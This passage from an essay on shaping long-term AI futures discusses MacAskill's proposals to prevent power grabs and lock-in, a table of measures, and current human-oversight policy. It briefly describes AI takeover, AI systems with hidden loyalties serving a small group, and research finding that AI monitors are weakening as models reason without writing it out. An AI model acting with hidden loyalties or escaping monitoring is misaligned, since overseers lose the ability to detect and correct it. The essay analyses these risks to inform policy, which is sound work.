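Governments could also delay large-scale claims in space. Whoever seized the unclaimed resources of the solar system alone could gain about a billion times as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun, enough to outgrow every rival without a war. Forethought suggests that restrictions could take effect only once they become relevant, such as when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. Such a rule may be easier to agree on now, while few governments expect anyone to settle other star systems soon.

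To prevent permanent autocracy, companies and governments would have to stop any small group from using AI to seize power. The main dangers are AI systems loyal to one leader, systems with hidden loyalties, and capabilities that only a few people can use. Possible safeguards include buying military AI from several suppliers, requiring AI to refuse to help with a coup, and limiting access even for senior executives. Forethought is also concerned that democracies could become autocratic once they no longer need human workers or soldiers.

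A slower transition to advanced AI would give people more time for all of this. MacAskill is particularly concerned about an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement. The United States and China each have a reason to race ahead if the other slows down, but neither government would want an economy that doubles every six months and threatens its hold on power. They could also share the enormous gains, since getting 80% for certain is better than an 80% chance of getting everything and a 20% chance of getting nothing.

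One of MacAskill's ideas for slowing AI is to give AIs welfare rights and make companies pay them for their work, which could also reduce suffering directly. Development would probably slow down. The AIs would have less reason to take over, and people would get used to treating them well. But countries that adopted such rules alone would fall behind, and it would be hard to check whether others were complying.

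These measures can conflict. A country with a large lead could slow down and still stay ahead, but it could also use the lead to rule everyone else. Helping democracies build AI faster might stop autocracies from dominating, but it could also speed up the race that MacAskill wants to slow.

### A third kind of work

Some of this work improves the futures in which humans keep control, so it belongs in the middle term of the expected-value formula. An expiry date on a space treaty is an example. It is neither prevention nor softening, because it does not stop an AI from taking over or make an AI that has taken over less cruel. If AI failure were impossible, prevention and softening would be pointless, but keeping options open would be just as important.

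The table shows roughly what different measures would do if they worked.

| Measure | Chance of AI failure | Option under human control |
|---|---|---|
| Technical alignment work | Lower | Better tools for reducing suffering, but also for lock-in |
| Backup goal for an AI | About the same | About the same |
| Permanent world government | Possibly lower | Weaker |
| Expiry dates for laws and treaties | About the same | Stronger |
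| Delay in claiming space | About the same | Stronger |
| Slower AI development | Probably lower | Probably stronger |

On these judgments, slowing AI development looks attractive because it helps in both ways, but this depends on how governments do it. An agreement among several countries would probably preserve more choices than a single project powerful enough to force everyone else to stop.

The option-value argument is often a reason to put prevention first, but it applies more directly to this third kind of work. Someone who values human control because people may later choose to reduce suffering should also care about expiry dates and space law. They might even prefer to fund work on those if alignment already receives far more money and a small sum would achieve more elsewhere. MacAskill's proposals are too new for anyone to know whether a small sum would achieve more there.

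### Human control in current practice

Companies and governments now defend human control, but mostly for reasons other than suffering. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that Claude should generally give priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. The stated reason is that today's models may be mistaken or have flawed values, so people need to be able to correct them. This option-value argument concerns fixing AI and does not depend on people using their control to reduce suffering. It also leaves open what should happen when models become more trustworthy.

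In November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (*We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He warned that AI may soon be able to improve itself in ways that people cannot fully understand or be sure of controlling. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public good.

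The compact would mainly support prevention. Burnham also said that elected governments should shape AI's future, which would rule out some kinds of lock-in, but the four guardrails do not limit how long a government may use AI to hold power. A rule that humans must always stay in control is also meant to be permanent. It would protect every choice people can make while in charge, but it would rule out ever handing power to AIs, even if they proved kinder than people. Giving up that option for now seems reasonable, given how little anyone knows about AI's values today, though Anthropic's position is closer to a temporary limit than Burnham's is.

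Stepping in also requires people to notice that something is wrong. Developers often use one AI to monitor another's actions and written reasoning, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. For example, models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning.

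This matters for lock-in as well as AI failure. If monitors cannot tell what an AI is really doing, they may also miss one that secretly works for a general or a chief executive. Humans would then still control AI, as Burnham wants, but most would have no say in its use.
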